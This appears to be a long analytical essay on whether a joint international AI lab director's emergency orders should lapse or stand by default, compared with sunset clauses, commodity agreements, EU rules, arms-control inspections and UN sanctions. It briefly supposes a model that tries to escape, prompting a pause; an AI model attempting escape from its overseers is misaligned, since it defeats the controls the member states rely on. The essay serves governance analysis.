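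Ackerman defended the supermajorities by pointing to similar rules elsewhere in the American constitution, such as the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, which are meant to restrain passions. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, feared that his votes might inflame them instead. They drew on research by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggesting that people often hide their doubts when a group seems to be reaching consensus, and that groups of like-minded people move towards extremes. Repeated discussion can make this worse, and so can a supermajority requirement. Ackerman answered that some of this research was about jurors, who are new to collective decisions, while politicians routinely hear competing arguments. Delegates to a lab's council would be more like the politicians, and most would be voting on instructions from their governments, so group pressure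 would have less chance to sway them.

Tribe and Gudridge also object that the emergency powers would be too broad and too short-lived. Much of what prevents a second attack is dull, permanent work, such as getting agencies to share information properly. The same is probably true of AI security. After a break-in, the director might disconnect a model for a week, but the lab would then need permanent, tighter access controls, and an emergency order is a poor way to introduce those under either default.

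Ackerman and Cole also disagreed over whether one vote should cover every emergency power. Cole wanted different limits for different powers, since people might accept soldiers on the streets for a few days and other measures for much longer. Ackerman accepted that a single vote could be wasteful, since a government might set up expensive checkpoints around reservoirs and Congress might end the emergency two months later. He still preferred one vote on the whole package, because representatives who vote on a dozen separate powers can hide their responsibility from the public. That reason is weaker for a lab, because few voters will follow the council's proceedings, and the governments that do can keep track of several votes. A package vote would also stop a state from voting to reconnect a model that turned out to be safe while keeping a dangerous training run paused.

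One of Cole's criticisms applies to any lapse rule, because a short measure can end before the deadline for confirming it. In Ackerman's original plan, the security services would have to justify or release each detainee after 45 to 60 days, so many detentions would be over before the rising majorities needed to extend the emergency applied to them. A director's order to deploy an unapproved model for one week would also end before a 30-day confirmation deadline.

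Cole also objected that officials can avoid the limits on an emergency power by using an ordinary power that does the same job. After September 2001, Congress let the attorney general detain foreign terrorism suspects, but required charges within seven days. More than two years later, the attorney general had never used this power. The government had instead detained over 5,000 foreigners under existing immigration and criminal laws, many of them for much longer than seven days without charge. Ackerman agreed that this was a problem and wanted Congress to repeal overlapping powers when it created a new one. If a lab director can also stop a run for "maintenance" with no deadline, the founders will have to restrict that power as well.

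### Does a forced vote make anyone look?

Under the lapse rule, each state has to confirm the order, reject it or visibly fail to answer. If the order later turns out to be a mistake, nobody can claim that the director acted without support. Ackerman expected having to vote on the record to keep legislators attentive, because people who had suffered from curfews or detention would be angry with whoever had voted to continue them. But Tribe and Gudridge thought that after a few false alarms the declarations would become an empty political exercise.

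British experience mostly supports the sceptics. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* examines anti-terrorism powers that lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve their renewal. When the House of Lords debated renewing indefinite detention for foreign terrorism suspects in 2003, four members spoke, including the minister who had proposed the renewal. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which placed restrictions on suspects. A Commons committee later spent 32 minutes on whether to renew the successor scheme for five years. One member, Richard Arkless, had expected the government to explain how well the scheme had worked, but it had not.

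Low attendance is evidence against the claim that a deadline is enough to produce scrutiny, though it doesn't prove that Parliament should have let these powers expire. Some members may have stayed away because they already knew how they would vote, or because the threat had plainly not gone away. Berman argues that sunsets fail in the same way in the United States because circumstances change less by the expiry date than supporters expect, and because supporters underestimate how far the president dominates counter-terrorism policy. France's emergency after the attacks of November 2015 fits the pattern, since it was initially set for 12 days but was renewed until 2017, according to an article from Temple University.

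Lauenroth draws a more hopeful lesson from Section 702, an American law that allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Revelations that people in the FBI had misused it led to calls for its abolition, and the approaching expiry dates in 2023 and 2024 forced the government to defend the programme in public. The outcome may have differed from the British cases because Section 702 already had determined opponents. A deadline gives opponents an occasion to object and some leverage, but it doesn't create opposition where nobody cares enough to object. On a lab's council, a costly pause would probably draw critics, but a quiet restriction on one research team might be renewed as casually as the British control orders were.

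### Ending an order by staying away

Supporters of continuation worry less about a director who keeps emergency powers too long than about a state that wants a necessary order to fail. Suppose someone has stolen a copy of the joint lab's best model. The director stops all member states from downloading its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, until engineers find the leak. One member has been using the weights in its own national AI programme and wants access again. If the treaty requires ten votes for confirmation and only nine other states support the order, that member can make it lapse by withholding its vote.

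Under the lapse rule, that member doesn't have to argue against the order or even vote. Its delegate can miss the vote, citing illness or a wait for instructions, and the downloads resume at the deadline. Under the matching continuation rule, six states would have to vote to end the order, so the member would need five allies willing to say openly that the lab should ignore a theft. One state's absence can decide the outcome only when the vote is close. But a higher threshold for confirmation makes close votes more likely, and a few allied states staying away together can end an order with wider support.

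Counting only votes cast would remove much of this advantage, and the council could publish the names of absent members to discourage absence. A treaty could also require every state to keep a delegate with voting authority available. None of these measures would help if the emergency had cut off the delegates' communications.

When orders stand unless states revoke them, the same rival can use its absence differently. If the director has paused the joint lab's training run, a state with a competing programme may be glad to see its partners fall behind. It can stay away from the revocation vote and so help keep the pause in force without having to defend it. The default therefore determines whether a rival's absence can help end a needed order too soon or keep a needless one in force too long, and the founders would have to judge which they fear more.

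### Waiting for the date

A known expiry date also lets people plan around it. Finke worries that AI developers might spend the last months of a treaty pause preparing to speed up, and an intruder could use an emergency order's expiry date in a similar way. An intruder who learns that a disconnected model will come back online on day 31 can leave a hidden way in untouched until then. A continuation rule gives the intruder no date to wait for. The lapse rule can also create some uncertainty for an attacker if the council is likely to renew the order, but then the deadline restrains the director less.

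Legislators can also use the expiry date. In early June 2026, a week before Section 702 was due to expire, a Senate vote on extending it failed, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that on 11 June, the day before the law was due to expire, the House failed to pass a short extension and its members left for a recess. The dispute had become mixed up with a simultaneous battle over who should oversee the intelligence agencies until a permanent chief took over, which DiMolfetta (2026) described in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*.

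Supporters of continuation expect similar bargaining on an international council, with any member holding the deciding vote demanding more as the deadline approaches. Lauenroth notes that Congress had renewed this law, Section 702, late before, in the early hours of the morning after it expired in April 2024.

The consequences of missing a deadline may be smaller than people fear. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported disagreement about what a lapse would mean, although lawmakers had long warned of the danger. If an order pausing a training run lapsed, the effect would be much clearer, because someone would restart the run.

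The Section 702 disputes can also be used to argue against deadlines. *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, an article on the Lawfare website, argues that Congress can amend a defective security law at any time and shouldn't need an expiry date to oversee intelligence agencies. The writer, though sceptical of sunsets, wonders whether they have some value after all. Under a continuation rule, a council could also revoke an order at any time, provided that a member puts it on the agenda and the others attend. Supporters of lapse doubt that this would happen, because a council without a deadline can keep postponing the decision.

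### Why delegate at all?

Governments often give powers to bodies they do not fully control, such as central banks and the European Commission. Political scientists who study this call the governments principals and the bodies agents. Their research includes perhaps the best argument for letting orders stand unless states revoke them, but also a warning.

In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguished two reasons for delegating. Governments may want to save time or use someone's expertise. In that case they want the agent to do what they would have done, so close control makes sense. But governments may also delegate because they do not trust their own future decisions. A government that has promised low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so it gives the decision to an independent central bank. Close control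 of the bank would defeat the purpose. Majone compared this kind of agent to a trustee, who must be able to resist the people who appointed them.

Suppose the 15 founding states agree, before any emergency, that a model which tries to escape must stay paused until engineers understand why. They know that during such a pause billions in hardware will be idle, a rival lab will be catching up, and some of them will want to restart. Under a lapse rule, the states must decide again when they are most tempted to restart, and training resumes if enough of them waver or they fail to agree. A continuation rule holds them to their earlier promise unless enough of them openly vote to break it.

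The comparison with central banks is imperfect. A central bank usually has a narrow task and a published target, so outsiders can tell when it is failing. A director with emergency powers has to decide what counts as an emergency, and there is no regularly published measure of the risk of a model escaping. Majone's reasoning therefore fits best when the director is enforcing a rule the states have already adopted. It gives less support to an order the director has had to invent, because there is no earlier promise to protect.

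Mark Pollack's *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997) examines how much freedom the European Commission had from its member states. The states delegated partly to reduce the work of making every decision themselves and to fill gaps in treaties that could not cover every situation. The Commission's freedom then depended on what it knew that the states did not, how far the states disagreed, and how many had to agree to overrule it.

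States that expect to be slow or divided have good reason to let a director act for them. Cancelling the director's orders whenever the states are slow or divided would take away much of what they wanted, which is an argument for letting orders stand. But the same divisions can keep states from revoking the orders of a director who has gone too far, which is an argument for letting orders lapse. Pollack also noted that an agent may adjust its behaviour in advance to avoid punishment. If a council never revokes an order, it may be unable to control its director, or the director may be taking care not to issue orders that the states would revoke, and no one can tell which from the voting record alone.

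### Should the states simply defer?

The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that courts should generally defer to the government in a crisis. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) extended the argument to Congress. They reasoned that the executive has better information, can keep secrets and can act quickly. They accepted that it would make mistakes, but saw little reason to expect judges or legislators to make fewer.

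Posner and Vermeule also disputed two common arguments for tight limits. One is that frightened officials overreact. They replied that fear can make people pay attention to a danger they had neglected, and that if panic does distort judgement, legislators are as likely to panic as presidents. The other is the "ratchet", the idea that each emergency leaves government with powers it never gives back. They found no convincing account of why this should happen in general, and governments have dropped wartime restrictions after wars ended.

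A hostile review in The American Conservative uses the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War to attack Posner and Vermeule's assumptions about presidents in emergencies, and points out that President Roosevelt's own attorney general opposed the order. About 110,000 people lost their liberty, and Cole notes that the authorities found no spy or saboteur among them. But Cole's account gives limited support to those who trust legislatures, because Congress repeatedly voted money to run the camps. Cole therefore wanted stronger courts, while Posner and Vermeule wanted more deference to the executive, but none of them expected a legislature to do much to restrain a president in wartime.

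Even if Posner and Vermeule are right, a council that trusts its director can defer just as well under a lapse rule, by voting to confirm every order. Their argument therefore favours continuation mainly when the council can't decide in time or would decide badly. It also needs adjusting for an unelected director. A president who misuses emergency powers may lose the next election, but the director of a joint lab answers only to the member states, and letting orders continue when the states don't act weakens that only check.

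### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how often councils fail to vote for reasons unrelated to the order. If delegates can almost always get instructions before the deadline, an order that lapses will usually have lacked support, but if they often can't, the lapse rule will end orders that most states want. It also matters whether states miss votes deliberately. Supporters of continuation expect rivals to do so, and the voting records of existing organizations might confirm or disprove this.

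They also make different predictions about directors. Ackerman's approach assumes that emergencies are usually short and that the people in charge prolong them. Cole doubted that emergencies are usually short, and the assumption about the people in charge might be wrong at a lab whose member states punished its director for every lost week of training. Such a director might lift pauses too early, and an expiry date would then add to the danger.

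The two sides also disagree about what states do when a deadline forces them to vote. The British renewals suggest that many would approve an order with little scrutiny, and the fights over Section 702 suggest that some would bargain until just before the deadline. Finally, supporters of lapse believe that governments would refuse to join a lab if its director's orders stood until states revoked them. Only the governments know whether that is true, and the terms they have accepted in earlier treaties may be a better guide than their statements in negotiations.

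## Which default have international organizations written into their rules?

Governments have agreed to both defaults, sometimes in the same document. The closest precedents for a lab director come from the tin and rubber agreements, treaties through which states once tried to steady the world prices of those commodities. Each let the chief executive of its organization halt the main operation alone, but the halt ended unless member states voted to keep it.

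### A halt to tin buying

The International Tin Council ran a buffer stock, a store of tin that its manager used to influence the price. The United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1981) obliged the manager to buy tin when the price fell to a floor set by the member states, and to sell when it reached a ceiling 30 per cent higher. Under Article 29, the council could suspend this buying or selling if it thought continuing would defeat the agreement's purposes. Between sessions, the council's Executive Chairman held that power.

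A Chairman who halted operations had to convene the council at once, and it had to meet within 14 days. The council could then confirm the halt or cancel it. If it reached no decision, operations resumed. Even after confirming the halt, the council had to reconsider it at least every six weeks, and the halt ended unless the council decided to continue it. This is a lapse rule for an order that halts operations.

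Decisions needed a majority of the votes cast by producing countries and a separate majority of those cast by consuming countries. Each bloc had 1,000 votes, divided among its members mainly according to how much tin they produced or used. Abstentions did not count as votes, so they helped neither side. The default could still decide the outcome if the two blocs disagreed.

If the price is at the floor and the Chairman stops the buying, the halt lapses if producers with 501 of their bloc's 1,000 votes want the buying to continue, even if every consuming country supports the halt. If the price is at the ceiling and the Chairman stops the selling, consumers can end the halt in the same way. The lapse rule therefore protected whichever bloc a halt would hurt. If the agreement had required the same double majority to cancel a halt, the bloc that gained from the halt could have used a reverse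 veto to keep it in place.

That may be the best reason for the drafters' choice, and it would apply to a lab whose members form two groups. If five states host the lab's computers, ten only use its models, and the treaty requires a majority in each group to confirm or revoke an order, either group could end an order under a lapse rule or preserve it under a continuation rule.

The agreement also made it harder for a member to block a vote by staying away. A session needed delegates holding two-thirds of each bloc's 1,000 votes. A single country could hold up to 450, and the absence of one that large would leave its bloc with too few votes for a session. But the council could meet again after at least seven days with a quorum of 500 votes from each bloc, so that country's absence alone could no longer prevent a vote.

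Article 29 does not specify how this fits with the 14-day limit. If the first session failed on day 14, the second could not be held before day 21, and the text gives no date on which operations resume. A lawyer could argue that the halt ended on day 14, or that it lasted until the council had met and failed to decide. The article also does not prevent the Chairman from ordering a new halt after the session. A lab's treaty would need to settle both points, since a director who believes a model is dangerous will look for any lawful way to keep it switched off.

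### The rubber agreement's stricter version

Article 36 of the International Natural Rubber Agreement of 1987 has a similar clause. The Executive Director had to consult the council's chairman before halting buffer stock operations. The council then had to meet within ten days and could confirm the halt only by a "special vote", the agreement's term for an enlarged majority. The council reviewed the halt at least every three months, and operations resumed at each review unless another special vote extended the halt.

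The clause also requires a special vote to cancel a halt, but this makes little difference because the halt ends if the session fails to decide. Members who want operations to resume only have to stop the other side from reaching the enlarged majority.

Another clause in the rubber agreement set the opposite default. Under Article 28, the Executive Director could call on member states for money if the buffer stock manager certified that the stock might need it within four months. Members had to pay within 60 days. Members holding 200 votes could demand a special session to change or reject the call, but if the council reached no decision, the members had to pay.

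So a deadlock in the council cancelled the Executive Director's order to stop but left the order to pay in force. Both defaults kept the buffer stock running, and the drafters seem to have chosen them to serve the organization's purpose. The two would look inconsistent if the drafters had been deciding how far to trust the Executive Director.

The tin and rubber clauses should probably not count as two independent choices. Both agreements were negotiated under the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), and their wording is so close that the drafters very likely worked from a common model.

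### Did anyone use these powers?

UNCTAD's *Evaluation of the International Natural Rubber Agreements of 1979, 1987 and 1995* (1997) covers the rubber stock's purchases and sales from 1981 to the start of 1997 and mentions no emergency halt by the Executive Director. The manager bought about 357,000 tonnes by the end of 1985, sold all of it by early 1989, then built up a second stock of nearly 222,000 tonnes and sold that in 1994.

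The agreement's price rules may have made emergencies rarer. They moved the reference price, on which the buying and selling prices depended, towards the market price. If the market price averaged more than 15 per cent below the reference price over six months, the reference price fell by 5 per cent. Under the 1979 agreement, the council could choose a smaller change. In May 1982 the reference price fell by only 1 per cent, from 210 Malaysian/Singapore cents a kilo to 207.9. The 1987 agreement let the council vote only for a change larger than 5 per cent. In July 1990 the price fell by the full 5 per cent, from 218.1 cents to 207.2.

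The tin agreement had the opposite default for prices. If the tin council could not agree on a new range, the old one stayed in force, however far the market had moved. UNCTAD notes that the rubber rules were meant to avoid price limits that a full or empty buffer stock could no longer defend, and the tin council ran into that problem. Importing countries also credited the rubber agreement's success to wide membership and sufficient money, so the price rules were not the only difference between the two agreements.

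### How the tin council ran out of money

When the sixth agreement began in 1982, the United States and Bolivia had left, Brazil had never joined, and mines were producing more tin than the world used. The buffer stock bought 51,665 tonnes that year to hold up the price (Mallory 1990, *Conduct Unbecoming*). The price floor was set in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, while the council borrowed and traded mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the cost of defending the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

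The manager found ways to keep buying. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, explains that the manager borrowed against tin already in the stock, used the money to buy more, and borrowed against that too. In other deals, a dealer held tin off the market on the council's behalf but remained the tin's legal owner, so it did not count towards the manager's limit of 62,823 tonnes. When the scheme collapsed, the official stock was 62,136 tonnes, according to SUNS (1987), a bulletin on trade and development.

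Canada wanted a lower floor price, but Malaysia refused. In March 1985 the council let the manager trade below the floor but did not lower it. Mallory writes that Malaysia alone could block a change because important decisions needed two-thirds of each bloc. That requirement does not appear in the agreement's article on prices, so Malaysia may have needed an ally to block one. In May the Executive Chairman warned members that without effective controls the market might collapse, leaving the council unable to pay its debts.

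A stronger pound then reduced the sterling value of the tin the banks held as security, so they asked for more. In September a group of producing countries agreed to plan a £60 million rescue, but the money did not come in time. In mid-October the banks froze the council's credit. On the morning of 24 October 1985, the buffer stock manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he was suspending operations for lack of funds, and the exchange stopped trading in tin. The price had been £8,330 a tonne the day before. Rogers records that it dropped to £6,000 within weeks and eventually below £4,000.

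Accounts of the council's debts vary widely. Rogers gives a figure of more than £300 million, while McFadden, in *The Collapse of Tin*, reports over £900 million of borrowing. According to SUNS, the council owed banks about £340 million and had also contracted to buy 63,504 tonnes of tin at an average of £8,900 a tonne, or another £565 million. Most of the larger figure was therefore probably the price of tin that the council had promised to buy. It had also agreed to sell 59,100 tonnes, but at the market price on or near delivery.

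The manager stopped buying because he had no money, not because the Chairman had issued an emergency order under Article 29. The agreement had never required him to buy without funds. The council met, could not agree on a rescue and adjourned for two weeks. If a Chairman's order had caused the halt, that deadlock would have obliged the manager to start buying again, but he would have had no money to do so. A default takes effect only if somebody can carry it out. A lab's treaty may provide that a training run restarts when a pause lapses, but the run will not restart if the electricity supplier has cut off the data centre or the engineers have resigned.

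The collapse does show what can happen when an instruction continues because states cannot agree to change it. The manager had to buy at the floor price unless the council told him otherwise. The members could not agree to lower the floor, put in more money or tighten export controls, so he kept buying and the debts grew. Rogers suspects that a less able manager would have failed sooner and left far smaller liabilities.

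The Chairman could have tried to stop the buying in May, when he gave his warning. To keep the halt in force, he would have needed a majority of the producers' votes, and the producers might well have let it lapse because the buying helped them. By then, the creditors would have had two weeks to wonder why the council had stopped buying. Nobody can know how the votes would have gone, but a chief executive who expects a halt to lapse and the attempt to do damage has good reason not to try. The same could be true of a lab director who thinks a model is dangerous but doubts that eight states will agree.

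The member states also knew too little about the buffer stock. They received edited reports on it every three months, long after the events, and the published figures left out the tin that dealers were holding for the council. Britain and the European Community tried to improve the reporting in 1983 but could not get the other members to agree. The manager could continue without a vote and so had little reason to explain the risks, as supporters of the lapse rule would expect, but the council's own confidentiality rules were also partly to blame.

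### Both defaults in one European decision

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 13 July 1987* set out standard ways for member governments to supervise the European Commission, the Community's executive. One procedure covered safeguard measures, such as emergency limits on a surge in imports. The Commission could decide on a measure and notify the member states, any of which could refer it to the Council, where the governments voted.

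The decision then offered two versions. Under variant (a), the Commission's measure stood unless the Council replaced it by a qualified majority within a time limit. Under variant (b), the Council could confirm, amend or revoke the measure by a qualified majority, and if it took no decision in time, the measure counted as revoked. Whoever drafted a new law chose the variant and set the time limit.

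Because both variants used the same supermajority, the choice between them mattered even when every government voted. The Community then had 12 members with 76 votes between them, and a qualified majority took 54. Under variant (b), a measure needed 54 votes to stay in force. Under variant (a), its opponents needed 54 votes to replace it, so 23 votes in its favour were enough to keep it. A measure with 40 votes for and 36 against would have stayed in force under variant (a) and lapsed under variant (b). For both variants to give the same result, variant (a) would have had to let 23 votes defeat a measure.

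Under variant (b), it seems that a measure could lapse only after a member state had referred it to the Council, and that a measure nobody objected to remained in force without a vote, because the text puts the right of referral before the rule on what happens if the Council does not act. A lab treaty could say explicitly that an emergency order stands unless a member challenges it, and that a challenged order lapses unless the council confirms it. The council would then spend no time on uncontroversial orders. But one hostile state could force a vote on every order, though it would have to do so openly.

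The same decision distinguishes between rejecting a measure and replacing it. For some ordinary measures that lacked the support of a committee of national officials, the Council had up to three months to act by qualified majority. If it did not, the Commission adopted the measure, but under one variant a simple majority of governments could stop it. Governments that disliked a measure for different reasons could therefore block it without agreeing on an alternative. A continuation rule could similarly let eight of the lab's 15 members revoke an order but require ten to rewrite it.

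The EU's current rule for urgent measures, Article 8 of Regulation 182/2011, combines the two defaults. Where a law allows it, the Commission can adopt a measure that applies immediately, but it must submit the measure to a committee of national officials within 14 days. If the committee votes against the measure by a qualified majority, the Commission must repeal it immediately. If the committee reaches no opinion, the measure stays in force, but normally for no more than six months.

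An urgent measure therefore stays in force if the committee gives no opinion, but only temporarily. EU committees often reach no opinion on disputed measures, so the Commission can expect to keep a disputed urgent act in force for close to the full six months. Under the same rule, a lab director's order could in practice stand for about six months without the states' approval, and the 14-day step would mainly protect states from an order that most of them strongly opposed.

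### Starting an inspection and stopping one

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of a site in that state's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, which takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The council can stop it only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision.

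If neither of those two states sits on the council, any 11 members can let the inspection go ahead by not voting against it, without having to say they believe the accusation. The 13 members who abstained or voted against the aerosols decision in 2021 would have been more than enough. The drafters evidently worried more that a suspect state's friends would protect it than that someone would make a false accusation.

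The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, finished four years later, requires states to vote before an inspection can begin. Its 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide. Approval needs 30 votes, which is more than a simple majority (26) but less than two-thirds (34). If the council doesn't approve the inspection, preparations stop. Negotiators called this a "green light" rule, in contrast to the chemical convention's "red light".

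But the default changes once inspectors arrive. They must submit a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Support from 27 members is therefore too little to start an inspection but enough to continue one. The default changes back for the most intrusive steps, since inspectors need 26 votes in favour to drill for evidence or stay beyond 60 days.

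A lab could apply the same idea to a pause. A director's order might need confirmation at first, then stay in force until the council ended it, with a new vote required before the director took a more drastic step such as deleting the model. The inspection rules are untested, however. The test-ban treaty has never come into force, and no state asked for a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years. States may not have wanted to start a process they could not control, but they also had less confrontational ways to raise a suspicion. The comparison is also limited, however the rules are drafted, because inspectors usually intrude on one country at a time, while a director's order may burden all 15 members.

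### Suspending the IMF's own rules

Under Article XXVII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, the Executive Board can respond to an emergency by suspending certain rules on the Fund's lending and other operations for up to a year. The managing director has no power to act alone in an emergency. A suspension requires 85 per cent of the total voting power, so the United States, with more than 15 per cent, can block it. Only the Board of Governors, on which every member country has a seat, can extend a suspension, for up to two more years and again with 85 per cent. As with EU sanctions, the measure lapses on its end date unless supporters win a vote to extend it. The Executive Board can end a suspension early by a simple majority of the voting power.

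With 15 equal votes, starting or extending a suspension takes 13 votes (85 per cent), and ending one early takes eight (a simple majority). If 13 states agree to suspend a rule and four of them later change their minds, the six opponents are too few to end the suspension early, and the nine supporters are too few to extend it beyond the first year. Under the Fund's rules, a small change of opinion therefore cannot end a suspension during its first year but can stop it from continuing after that.

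The Fund can do without giving one person emergency powers because its Executive Board works in continuous session at headquarters. If a joint lab's delegates also worked on site with authority to vote, the director would need to act alone only when a danger required a response within minutes or hours. Fifteen governments may not want to give their delegates that much freedom, particularly over a model whose use affects their own companies and armed forces.

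### National orders that need support from other countries

EU law also lets national regulators act first and involve the other countries afterwards. Under Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a regulator that sees an urgent threat to people's rights can issue an order that applies on its own territory for up to three months. The order then expires if nothing further happens. For a more lasting measure, the regulator can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board, which brings the national regulators together, decides by simple majority.

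Norway's data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, used this power in July 2023 against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. Datatilsynet banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising at them in Norway without a valid legal basis. The ban ran from 4 August to 3 November, and Datatilsynet fined Meta one million kroner for each day it failed to comply. Meta asked an Oslo court to block the order and lost.

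Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator normally led such cases. Datatilsynet could not extend its ban to other countries, and in late September it took the case to the Board, where Norway takes part without a vote. On 27 October the Board told the Irish regulator to impose a ban across the whole European Economic Area, which covers the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Irish regulator adopted its decision on 10 November, a week after the Norwegian order expired.

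The expiry date gave Datatilsynet a strong reason to make its case to the other regulators, and it won a much wider ban than it could have ordered alone. But the process took nearly all of the three months and still left a week without a ban on targeted advertising, even though the dispute was already well known and the regulators agreed on much of the law. That gap did limited harm, but letting a suspect model run again for a week could do far more. A lab's treaty might therefore keep an order in force while a decision to replace it is being carried out.

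The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, treats silence as approval. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds an AI system dangerous first tells the company to fix it. If the company does not, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. If none of them objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other states must also take appropriate action against the system.

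One objection is enough to prevent this, but it does not end the measure. The dispute goes to the Commission, which must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for the banned practices. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. A lab could likewise send a contested order to an independent panel, if the states could agree on one they trusted, so that the outcome would not depend on a divided council's failure to act.

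### What explains the choices?

The table sets the rules side by side. "Votes needed" refers to the vote that would change what happens by default.

| Rule | Who acts | Time allowed | Votes needed | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin agreement, Article 29 | Executive Chairman | Council meets within 14 days, then reviews at least every 6 weeks | Majority of votes cast in each bloc, to confirm | Operations resume |
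| Rubber agreement, Article 36 | Executive Director | Council meets within 10 days, then reviews at least every 3 months | Special vote, to confirm | Operations resume |
| European Community 1987, variant (a) | Commission | Set in each law | Qualified majority, to replace | Measure stands |
| European Community 1987, variant (b) | Commission | Set in each law | Qualified majority, to confirm or amend | Measure ends |
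| EU Regulation 182/2011, Article 8 | Commission | Goes to committee within 14 days | Qualified majority, to force repeal | Measure stands, normally for 6 months at most |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any member state | 12 hours | 31 of 41, to stop | Inspection goes ahead |
| Test-Ban Treaty, start of inspection | Any member state | 96 hours | 30 of 51, to approve | No inspection |
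| Test-Ban Treaty, after progress report | Inspection team | 72 hours | 26 of 51, to stop | Inspection continues |
| IMF, Article XXVII | Executive Board | 1 year | 85% of voting power, to extend | Suspension ends |
| GDPR, Article 66 | National regulator | 3 months at most | Simple majority of the Board, for an urgent binding decision | Order expires |
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | 3 months, or 30 days for banned practices | One objection, to send it to the Commission | Measure counts as justified |

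The table lists well-known examples, not a random sample, and several of the rules share an origin, so counting the rows would prove little. It is more useful to check which explanations are consistent with the examples.

Many of the rules return an organization to its normal work when members make no decision. Tin and rubber buying resumed, the IMF's ordinary rules come back into force, and members had to pay the rubber fund when the council could not decide. The chemical convention also fits this pattern if checking on suspected cheats is part of its normal work. The AI Act does not, because companies can normally sell their products across the EU, but silence keeps a product off the market.

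Trust in the person or body that acts does not explain much either. The GDPR and the AI Act both give urgent powers to national regulators, and the 1987 decision let lawmakers choose either default for the same Commission. The rubber agreement set opposite defaults for two decisions by the same Executive Director.

The harm that drafters feared most is a better guide to the default they chose. A chemical inspection that never takes place could leave a hidden weapons programme untouched, while an unnecessary one causes the inspected state some embarrassment and perhaps exposes some commercial secrets. A dangerous product left on sale may injure people, whereas a needless ban costs its maker money. In the commodity agreements, members feared that a halt would deprive one bloc of the price support it had paid for. That reasoning doesn't address a danger that grows while operations continue,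 so these agreements, though the closest precedents in form, may be poor guides to an order pausing a dangerous model.

Some defaults may have been adopted largely out of habit. The AI Act's rule on unopposed measures closely follows a model clause that the EU adopted in 2008 for laws on the safety of products such as toys and machinery. The clause is convenient for a national authority dealing with a company that will not withdraw a faulty product. It was not written for a director whose order could switch off a system that 15 governments depend on, so a lab's founders would have to decide whether its default suits them before copying it.

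## What happened when divided states had to end or renew a measure?

The UN Security Council and the European Union have both imposed sanctions that some of their members later wanted to end. Both eventually changed their default, but in opposite directions. The Security Council used to impose sanctions without an end date and began to add one. The EU's freeze on Russian money expired every six months unless members renewed it, until the EU removed the expiry date.

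### How one vote kept the sanctions on Iraq

The Security Council has 15 members, the same number as the imagined lab council, but five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and have a veto. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against it. Galbraith (2015) explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that undoing a resolution normally takes another resolution under the same voting rule. A single permanent member can therefore keep sanctions in force, even though it could not have imposed them alone. The legal scholar David Caron called this power the reverse veto in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy.

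Iraq is the best-known example. In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with it and set no end date. After the war, the Council promised to review the sanctions every 60 days and to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. But any change required a resolution, which the United States could veto. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the Council should lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. One member could thus add a condition that the Council had never adopted. The general trade ban lasted until May 2003, after the invasion that overthrew the Iraqi government.

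From 1996 Iraq could sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but each permission lasted only about 180 days. If the UN Security Council did nothing, the permission expired and the sanctions continued.

The reverse veto also kept old permissions in force. In November 1990 the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq. Nobody could repeal that resolution without American consent, and Galbraith notes that the United States later cited it, together with related resolutions, as legal grounds for the second Gulf war. States could reuse a lab director's enabling order in the same way. If the director let an unapproved model into the power grid to stop one attack, a state that could block repeal on its own might rely on the order years later for something quite different.

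Caron concluded that such resolutions do not expire by themselves once their purpose has gone. He proposed that each resolution include a voting rule for its own termination, under which a large majority could end the measure and no state would have a veto. If ending a measure required 12 of 15 votes, for example, it would take four members to keep it in force. Caron expected the change to give the ten non-permanent members more influence and to make resolutions easier to pass, because doubtful governments would know that the measures could be ended later.

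### Sanctions with an end date

The Council's simpler remedy was to set time limits on sanctions. In May 2000 it put a 12-month limit on an arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea, and the embargo ended on schedule. In March 2001 it limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year, and said it would consider Liberia's compliance when deciding whether to extend them. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) treated these limits as the end of sanctions without time limits in the Council's recent practice.

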